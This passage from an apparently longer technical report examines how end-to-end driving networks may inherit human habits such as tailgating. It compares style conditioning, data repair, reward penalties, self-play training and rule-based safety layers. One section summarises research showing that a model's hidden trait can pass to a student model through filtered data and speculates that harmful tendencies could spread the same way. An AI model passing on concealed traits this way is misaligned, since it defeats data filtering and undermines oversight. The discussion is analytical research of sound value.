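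Hao and colleagues labelled nearly 30,000 OpenScene clips as aggressive, normal or conservative. A set of rules classified each clip by the car's motion and its distance from others, with thresholds that depended on the type of road, and a vision-language model classified it from the video. A clip was labelled aggressive if either method classified it as aggressive, conservative only if both classified it as conservative, and normal otherwise. People reviewed difficult cases.

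The researchers then added the style as an input to several existing planners. For one of them, DiffusionDrive, they also requested the same style in every test scene, regardless of how the human had driven there. The scores below resemble NAVSIM's, but the researchers adjusted the standards for time to collision and progress for each style.

| Style requested | Collisions | Time to collision | Progress |
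|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 97.4 | 92.0 | 84.0 |
| Normal | 97.7 | 92.2 | 84.2 |
| Conservative | 98.2 | 95.0 | 81.4 |
| Original planner, no style input | 96.7 | 90.6 | 80.4 |

Requesting the conservative style instead of the aggressive one cut the points lost on time to collision from 8.0 to 5.0, but it also reduced progress by 2.6 points. The aggressive style made no more progress than the normal one, even though it is supposed to gain time. Even the aggressive style beat the original planner on all three measures, so part of the improvement must come from something other than calmer driving.

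The labels may be partly responsible. In *Composable Driving Style for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that the mix of scenes and speeds differs markedly between labels. They argue that in clips where the car is barely moving, the label reflects the scene more than the driver. A network asked for the conservative style might then drive as people do in slow, crowded streets rather than as a patient person would.

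Zheng and colleagues treat six existing planners as six drivers, so they don't have to label human drivers. For each one, they train a small add-on to their own planner to imitate it. They use the change that the add-on makes in the planner's internal activity as a style direction. This direction works like the steering vectors described earlier, except that the planner computes it anew for each scene. An engineer can strengthen, weaken or blend styles without retraining.

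To compare styles, the researchers combine peak acceleration, braking and jerk into a harshness score. Human driving scores zero, and one unit is the typical spread between planners. Their car scored 0.05 with the style of a planner called GTRS, about as smooth as the human drivers, and 3.24 with the style of DiffusionDriveV2. Both styles got full marks on NAVSIM's comfort component, and the harsher one got the higher total score, 94.1 against 90.3. The highest total, 95.4, came from a blend with a harshness of 2.66, so a developer who chose the style with the highest total would have picked one of the harsher ones.

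These styles come from networks, so the experiment doesn't show that the method can separate calm people from aggressive ones. A developer would still need to identify the calm people. Labelling errors cause the same problem as filtering errors. If the labeller in the filtering example called 10,000 aggressive clips calm, 1.1% of the clips labelled calm would be aggressive.

Conditioning also leaves the aggressive style in the network, where a setting or a software fault could activate it. Some researchers want the car to match its owner's driving style. *Driving Like Yourself* (2026) criticises most end-to-end systems for learning a single average style, and presents a way to adapt them to individual drivers while keeping them safe. If such a system treated safety as little more than avoiding collisions, it would learn to tailgate from a driver who does.

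Telling a network to drive calmly may not be enough. *Long-Horizon Consistent and Interaction-Aware World Models for Multi-Style End-to-End Driving* (2026) points out that a style command alone gives training no way to compare alternative paths under different styles. It therefore adds reinforcement learning, which scores what the network does.

### Repairing the driver's action

A developer could also keep the scene from an aggressive clip and replace the driver's actions. Chen, Yong and Sun (2025) describe a method that could in principle do this in *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning with Diffusion Models*. They tested it on a simulated robot arm, a robot hand and a two-legged walker, but not on driving.

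The program first compresses each recorded situation and each action into a short list of numbers and measures how isolated it is from its neighbours. It treats the less isolated half as sound. A diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, then learns from the sound pairs to remove noise from an action in small steps, given the situation. Another network estimates how corrupted each suspect action is, and the diffusion model removes that much noise. The same process repairs suspect situations whose actions look sound. If both parts look corrupted, the program discards the pair.

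Chen and colleagues corrupted expert demonstrations by adding random noise to 20% of the situations and actions. A robot arm trained on this data by ordinary cloning picked up and moved its object in 44% of attempts, and repairing the data raised that to 91%. The result depended heavily on how much of the data was trusted. The success rate was 54% with 90% of the data trusted, 33% with 40%, and only 3% with 30%. Filtering carries a similar risk, because a program that rejects too much data can leave a network unable to do its job.

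Aggressive driving differs from the noise in these experiments. A sensor error produces an unlikely action, which looks isolated in the data. Tailgaters all behave in much the same way, so thousands of their actions form a dense group that the program might accept as correct. At the stop sign, the method could even make the data worse. Full stops are rare there, so the program might treat one as an error and change it to a rolling stop.

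Recordings also limit what a repair can achieve. If the program replaces "stay close" with "ease off" in one frame, the next frame still shows the car ahead at the original distance, because the real driver stayed close. The developer would have to generate new images to show the gap opening.

### Habits that a filtered dataset can still pass on

Drivers have several habits at once, and a filter aimed at one of them may leave the others. Take the aggressive fifth of drivers again, who spend 60% of their following time below one second, while the rest spend 3%. If a filter drops all those moments, the aggressive drivers still supply

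0.2 × 0.4 / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.97) = 9%

of the remaining clips. Their following distance in these clips is acceptable, but they may still speed, accelerate hard or take short gaps at junctions. A developer who knows who drove each clip could exclude these people entirely, at the price of losing their good driving too.

A study of language models suggests that a trait can survive filtering of the training data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. They removed everything except plain numbers and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Harmful tendencies could pass through filtered numbers in the same way.

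The effect generally disappeared when the two models were built on different base models. A simplified version of the paper's mathematical argument shows why the starting weights matter. Suppose that both models start from the same weights, and that the teacher's trait comes from a small change to them, Δ. On any input, this shifts the teacher's output by roughly *J*Δ, where *J* measures how sensitive the output is to each weight. A small training step that makes the student's output more like the teacher's changes the student's weights by η*J*<sup>T</sup>*J*Δ, where η is the size of the step. The overlap between this and the teacher's own change is

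Δ · (η*J*<sup>T</sup>*J*Δ) = η|*J*Δ|²

which is never negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher or stays level with it, even if the input has nothing to do with the trait. With different starting weights the argument no longer holds.

A human driver doesn't share starting weights with a network, so subliminal learning can't explain how networks pick up habits from people. But it could matter if a company uses one version of its network to generate driving examples for the next. If the old version has learned to tailgate and both versions started from the same weights, the new one might pick up the habit even if the company removes every clip in which the old version tailgates. This is conjecture, and none of the driving experiments described so far tests it. Zheng and colleagues did pass driving styles from one planner to another, but their planner had a different design from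 its teachers and copied their visible driving, so ordinary imitation is enough to explain the result.

A developer could test the idea by training a network to tailgate and recording the paths it plans on empty roads, where it has nobody to follow. Two student networks would then learn only from those paths, one starting from the same weights the tailgater had started from and the other from different weights. If only the first student followed more closely in traffic than it had before, the habit would have passed through data that contained no tailgating.

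## Can it be trained out or overruled after imitation?

Filtering changes which recordings the network learns from, but they are all still recordings of human driving. A developer can also penalise bad driving during training, or install software that overrules the network on the road. Waymo published an early version of the penalty approach in 2018.

### Adding penalties to imitation

Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) found in *ChauffeurNet* that imitation alone was not enough, even with about 60 days of continuous expert driving. Their network received a top-down drawing of the scene, with boxes for other road users, instead of camera images. When trained with plain behaviour cloning, it sometimes got stuck behind a parked car or drove into it.

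The recordings contained no collisions, so the researchers created some by altering recorded paths. They moved the car by up to half a metre and turned it by up to 60 degrees partway along, then drew a smooth path back to the original route. Some of the altered paths ran into other cars or off the road. The training program penalised the network wherever its predicted position overlapped another road user or anything other than road. Altered examples counted a tenth as much as real ones, so that the network wouldn't learn to swerve. For a random half of all examples, the researchers left out the human driver's path and trained the network only on the penalties and a few related terms.

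In 20 simulated encounters with a parked car, this version hit the car 10% of the time. The others, including one that halved the weight on imitation throughout, hit it about half the time. The best version drove much better than plain cloning, even though its planned paths were further from the recorded ones.

The model also showed some aggression. In two of 20 encounters with a slow car, it tried to pass and grazed the left edge of the road. Bansal and colleagues call this "over aggressive" and saw similar attempts to pass slow vehicles in other unusual situations. They don't trace it to the expert drivers, and it may be a poor response to closing speeds that were rare in the recordings. The penalties would not have prevented tailgating either, because a car 20 m behind another at 30 m/s doesn't overlap with anything.

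### How a reward competes with imitation

Reinforcement learning takes this further by letting the network drive in a simulator and scoring the consequences. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, combine the two kinds of training in one objective:

maximise E[ Σ<sub>t</sub> γ<sup>t</sup> *R*(*s*<sub>t</sub>, *a*<sub>t</sub>) ] + λ E[ log π(*a* | *s*) ]

The first term is the total reward *R* the network can expect when it drives. The factor γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count a little less. The second term is the behaviour cloning score described earlier, averaged over the recordings, and λ sets how much imitation counts.

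The stop sign shows how λ decides whether a habit survives. Suppose that a fraction *p* of drivers roll through, that the network rolls with probability *q*, and that rolling costs a penalty *c*. The objective becomes

−*cq* + λ[*p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*)]

and its best value is where

*c* / λ = (*p* − *q*) / (*q*(1 − *q*))

The table gives the resulting *q* for the stop sign and for the earlier example in which 20% of drivers tailgate.

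| Penalty for the habit | Stop sign: 99.5% of drivers roll | Following: 20% of drivers tailgate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 20% |
| 0.1 λ | 99.4% | 18% |
| λ | 93% | 11% |
| 10 λ | 10% | 2% |
| 100 λ | 1% | 0.2% |

A penalty of about 2λ is enough to make stopping more likely than rolling. To get the same result by weighting clips, the developer had to count each rolling clip less than 1/199 as much as a full stop. A reward is more effective because the network can try stopping in the simulator and score well for it, no matter how rarely people stopped.

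Rolling stops never disappear completely while λ, the weight on the imitation term, is above zero, because that term severely penalizes a network for ruling out something drivers did. If the reward doesn't penalize rolling stops, they remain exactly as cloning left them. A developer therefore has to think of rolling stops, or measure them, before using a reward to remove them.

### What rewards have achieved

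Lu and colleagues, most of them at Waymo, split more than 100,000 miles of San Francisco driving into ten-second segments. They estimated how likely each segment was to end in a collision or near miss if an existing planner drove it, and trained on the riskiest 10%. The reward function penalized only collisions and leaving the road. They compared the combined method with cloning, a variant of the adversarial method GAIL, and training on reward alone.

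| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% of segments | Failures, all segments | Distance covered, compared with the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Adversarial imitation | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reward only | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Imitation and reward | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

In the hardest segments, the combined method collided or left the road 38% less often than adversarial imitation. Across all segments it had no advantage, and it covered about 12% less ground than the human drivers. A small reward for progress recovered much of that distance with little loss of safety, but a large one made the driving worse.

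Setting λ to zero, which removes imitation from training, is a poor way to get rid of human habits. The network trained on reward alone swerved more, accelerated abruptly, and did worse than cloning across all segments. Imitation supplied much of the ordinary driving skill that the reward didn't describe.

It also supplied the network's knowledge of traffic rules, since Lu and colleagues did not reward obeying them. Any tailgating in the recordings was equally free to pass through. The collision term was

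min(*d* − 1, 0)

where *d* is the distance in metres to the nearest vehicle. It is zero at any distance above one metre, so the first row of the earlier table applies to a car that follows 20 m behind another.

Reinforcement learning has since become much stronger. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) lists published scores on nuPlan, a closed-loop benchmark that gives planners the true positions of other road users. In tests where traffic reacts to the car, CaRL, a 2025 planner trained by reinforcement learning, scored 90.6, compared with 82.8 for a planner trained by imitation and 92.1 for a leading rule-based one. The scores don't measure whether CaRL follows other cars more closely than a calm driver would.

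A reward can also bring imitation back in. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rollout from Sampling*, fine-tuned networks that simulate traffic. They warn that relying too much on imperfect human recordings "may perpetuate unsafe behaviors". Yet their reward for a movement without a collision is

exp(−α × distance from the recorded movement)

which is highest when the simulated car does exactly what the human did. If the human tailgated without crashing, a simulated car that does the same gets full marks. The fine-tuning raised one network's realism score from 0.759 to 0.768, but a stronger network barely changed.

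### Fine-tuning towards aggression

Li, Ren and colleagues (2025), working partly at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, used reinforcement learning to make a driving network more aggressive. They describe their method, TrajHF, in *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They argue that imitation favours the most common behaviour and leaves cars too timid in some situations, such as behind a slow vehicle.

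They began with moments when a driver took over from the car's software, sorted into classes such as "too aggressive" and "too conservative". These helped them find similar situations in a much larger collection of recordings, from which they built a set of clips showing aggressive human driving. For each scene, the network proposed eight paths. The reward *r* for each path was higher the closer it came to the aggressive driver's path, and training favoured paths that beat the group's average:

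advantage = (*r* − average of the eight rewards) / standard deviation of the eight rewards

A second term kept the network from straying too far from its original behaviour.

Five professional labellers compared paths from the original and tuned networks in 199 scenes, without knowing which was which, and judged which better matched the aggressive style. They rated the tuned network as better or equal 75% of the time, compared with 65% for a network given ordinary further training on the same clips. The researchers had picked scenes where the original network was furthest from the style they wanted, so we can't infer much about everyday driving from these figures.

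In one scene, the original network planned to stay behind people walking or cycling in the road, while the tuned one planned to pass them in the oncoming lane. Tuning reduced the network's average distance from the aggressive drivers' paths from 1.49 m to 1.12 m. It also made the network's proposals about 29% less varied on the researchers' measure, so a later stage of software would have fewer calm alternatives to choose from.

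Li and colleagues write that their method preserves safety and report a NAVSIM score of 94.0, but that score is for a version without the Li Auto recordings. They judged the aggressive version only by its distance from human paths and by the labellers' choices, so its effect on crash risk is unknown.

Restoring aggression through fine-tuning took only 66,693 frames, about 1% as many as the six million samples in the largest initial training set. A company could carefully filter its recordings and then undo that work by fine-tuning on a few clips chosen because the driving seemed pleasantly brisk. The same procedure should work in the other direction, with clips of patient drivers, but Li and colleagues did not try this.

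Raters' preferences can have a similar effect when they set the reward directly, as in earlier work on lane changes that Li and colleagues cite. Suppose that filtering has reduced the chance of overtaking a cyclist in a tight spot to 5%, and that 60% of raters prefer the overtaking path to the waiting one. A standard model of such choices makes the reward for overtaking higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4). If a penalty with weight β holds the network close to its original behaviour, then

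new odds = old odds × (0.6 / 0.4)<sup>1/β</sup>

With β at 0.1, the odds of overtaking rise from 0.0526 to 0.0526 × 57.7 = 3.0, so the network overtakes 75% of the time. The numbers are invented, but they show how a slight majority of raters can turn a rare manoeuvre into the usual one.

### Whose style should the car have?

In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested whether brisk drivers want a brisk car. Fifteen students each drove a 9.6-mile route in a simulator. In a later session, they rode as passengers through parts of it in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and their own. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed out the jitter so that participants would not recognise their own driving.

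On average, participants preferred a more defensive driving style than their own, though most thought they were choosing their own. In each task, 80 to 93% preferred the style they believed was closest to how they drove, but 46 to 67% misidentified their own style. Preferred style correlated at 0.86 with supposed own style, which correlated at only 0.40 with actual style.

The preference also depended on the situation. It was statistically significant in two of the four tasks, a lane change around a slow car and a left turn at a traffic light. In another task, participants drove so cautiously that the style they preferred was on average more aggressive than their own. The study had 15 participants, most of them young, and used a simulator that didn't move, so it can't establish what the public wants. But it suggests that the way people drive may not be the way they want to be driven, so a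 system that copied each owner could be more aggressive than many owners would choose.

Basu and colleagues asked only the people in the car about their preferences. A passenger who enjoys slipping into short gaps bears some of the risk, but so does the driver who has to brake. Neither Basu's participants nor TrajHF's labellers represented that driver. Averaging the preferences of more passengers would not fix this, but a minimum following distance could, because it would apply whatever the passengers prefer.

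### Learning without human drivers

A network can't copy human habits from its training actions if no human driver supplies them. The American company Applied Intuition trained such a system in 2026. According to the paper *TerraTransfer++*, it learned to drive by self-play, in which one network controls every vehicle in a simplified simulator. Each vehicle gets a goal 20 to 100 metres ahead. The reward is a sum of terms for reaching the goal, avoiding collisions, comfort, lane position, speed and obeying traffic rules. Training covered over 2.4 billion kilometres in 96 hours.

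This first network receives exact positions and road geometry, not camera images. The researchers therefore recorded it driving in simulation and used the recordings to train a second network to plan several seconds ahead in the same way. They then trained a camera-based network to reproduce these decisions from images. The images came from real cars with human drivers, in the nuPlan collection, but the target for each image came from the self-play system. If the human was tailgating when the camera took the picture, the camera-based network learned what the self-play system would do at that distance.

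The resulting planner scored 95.5 on NAVSIM version 1, slightly above the human drivers' 94.8. On a difficult part of version 2, it scored 59.4, while DriveZero-Scale, a larger version of DriveZero that also uses no human demonstrations, scored 57.1. On HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator with realistic camera images, Look lists 54.7 for TerraTransfer++, 48.7 for DriveZero-Scale and 42.6 for DriveZero. The comparison is rough because the tests used different versions of the simulator and TerraTransfer++ had trained on some of the simulator's images. DriveZero did better in the most extreme scenarios (28.7 against 16.1), where most of the added cars steer straight at the tested car.

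These results are strong evidence that a network can be competitive without copying human driving and its faults. But people still choose the reward, and self-play can produce habits that look human. The self-play network was trained without any human trajectories, yet its movements resembled real traffic about as closely as those of the strongest networks trained to simulate traffic.

### Aggression from a reward for progress

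A network that gains points for progress and loses them for crashes will take a risk when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss. Suppose that each second saved earns one point and a crash costs 1,000. Taking a tight gap that saves ten seconds then pays whenever the probability of a crash is below

10 / 1,000 = 1%

If the network accepts gaps with up to about a 1 in 100 risk of a crash, a car that took one gap at that limit every day would crash three or four times a year. To lower the limit to one in a million, the developer would have to raise the crash penalty to ten million points, and the network would need an enormous amount of simulated driving to learn to tell a safe gap from one with a 1 in 100,000 risk.

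Self-play could reward pushiness in another way. In Lu and colleagues' tests, other vehicles repeated their recorded movements, so a network could not gain anything by trying to make them yield. In self-play, the other vehicles learn to avoid collisions, so they may brake for a car that forces its way in. The TerraTransfer++ training also gives each vehicle its own random weights for the reward terms and supplies them to the network as input, so that one network learns "a continuum of driver preferences". Some of those simulated drivers presumably have a high weight for speed and a low one for comfort. The developer picks the weights for the finished car, and a poor choice could produce aggressive driving that the network did not learn from humans.

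Evidence for this is indirect. Large progress rewards worsened the results in Lu and colleagues' experiments. On NAVSIM, DriveZero made more progress than the human drivers but failed more time-to-collision checks, which would also fit such a trade-off, although the choice of scenes exaggerates the difference. A developer could test this more directly by varying only the progress weight and measuring headway and accepted gaps.

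Impatience is less likely to come from a simple reward. A minute spent waiting can't be recovered, so a network that maximises future reward should accept the same gap after the wait as on arrival if the traffic ahead is the same. It might still behave like an impatient driver, without having copied one, by accepting a shorter gap after a long wait. This could happen if the wait indicates heavy traffic with few better gaps to come, or if training runs end after a fixed time and the network can detect that little time is left.

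### Rules that overrule the network

A developer can check each plan before the car follows it, without retraining the network. Bansal and colleagues pointed out that software could restrict their network to paths that obey the speed limit. Subtracting a steering vector could also change behaviour without retraining, but only if the developer has found the right direction inside the network, whereas checking a rule requires only the plan and the traffic.

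The best-known set of rules is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017. Its following distance comes from a worst case. The car ahead brakes as hard as it can, at *b*<sub>max</sub>. The car behind keeps accelerating at *a* for a reaction time ρ, then brakes at *b*<sub>min</sub> or harder. To avoid a collision, it needs a gap of at least

*d*<sub>min</sub> = *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)² / (2*b*<sub>min</sub>) − *v*<sub>ahead</sub>² / (2*b*<sub>max</sub>)

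or zero if the result is negative. The first two terms are the distance covered during the reaction time, the third is the car's own braking distance, and the last is that of the car ahead. With both cars at 30 m/s, a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking of 6 and 8 m/s², the gap is

15 + 0.25 + 80.08 − 56.25 = 39.1 m

or a headway of 1.3 seconds. If the network plans to follow at 20 m, the rule makes the car brake.

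The minimum following distance depends heavily on the assumed braking. If the developer assumes that the car itself will also brake at 8 m/s², the minimum drops to 19.1 m, and the rule allows tailgating at 20 m. The rule prevents collisions under its assumptions, but a courteous distance may need to be longer.

Like the backup braking system described earlier, such a layer blocks an action but leaves the tendency in place, so the habit could reappear if the sensors misjudge the distance. The layer could also miss an emotional tendency altogether. If the limit is 1.3 seconds, a network that shortens its headway from 1.8 to 1.4 seconds after a cut-in never triggers the layer. But if developers find in the layer's log that it intervenes more often in the minute after a cut-in than at other times in similar traffic, the network may have the tendency that the provocation test looks for.

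More elaborate systems take over part of the driving. *ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Nanyang Technological University that works with several existing driving networks without changing their weights. A vision-language model identifies tasks such as merging, passing an obstacle or obeying a stop sign. A purpose-built program can then control the speed while the network continues to steer. After a merge or crossing, the system lets the network drive on trial before handing back control, and takes over again if the network can't continue. A safety filter checks every command.

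Huang and colleagues' system raised the share of Bench2Drive routes that a network called SimLingo completed successfully from 67% to 89%. The researchers had refined the system on that benchmark with another network, AutoMoT, so Longest6, a set of 36 routes that they kept for evaluation, is a fairer test. There, SimLingo's driving score rose from 22 to 47 out of 100 and AutoMoT's from 25 to 52. The gains are large, but the scores remain low, and the researchers did not measure tailgating or reactions to provocation. The system also ran the driving network on fewer than 29% of control steps. On the rest, the system used the network's earlier plans or its own programs, so the network's habits could still affect the driving through those plans.

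### Replacing the learned planner

Look went further and removed the learned planner. He wrote sixteen planners from textbook methods and connected them to UniAD, an end-to-end network whose internal stages produce readable outputs. UniAD still detected other vehicles and forecast their movements, but a hand-written program chose the path.

Nine of the sixteen textbook planners drove better than UniAD's own planner on HUGSIM. The best one raised the score from 32.0 to 41.8. It first searches for a route around stationary obstacles that the car can physically drive, then adjusts steering and speed to keep clear of moving vehicles. In one scenario, UniAD's planner ran into the back of a car moving at 2 m/s, while the textbook planner slowed down and followed it. In 31 of the 182 runs where UniAD's planner hit a car, the textbook planner completed the route with the same information about the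 traffic, so the learned planner's decisions were at fault in those runs.

The textbook planner also pulled away more gently, reaching 2.2 m/s after one second, while UniAD's planner reached 3.5 m/s. The gain was largest in scenarios where the two drove at similar speeds, so caution doesn't explain all of it. UniAD's faster start also doesn't show that it had inherited impatience, since Look did not compare UniAD with the human drivers in its training data.

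The best textbook planner brought no improvement against cars that steered straight at it, because UniAD's forecasts didn't predict that they would turn. It also strayed from its route more often at junctions. On the same scenarios, the learned system WA-JEPA scored 44.9, so replacing the planner is not always the better choice.

Hand-written planners can also pick up human habits. Look tuned the weights and clearance margins by trying random settings on recorded scenes and keeping those that gave few collisions and paths close to the human driver's. If the drivers in those scenes followed closely, this would favour a short following distance, although an engineer could find that setting and increase it.
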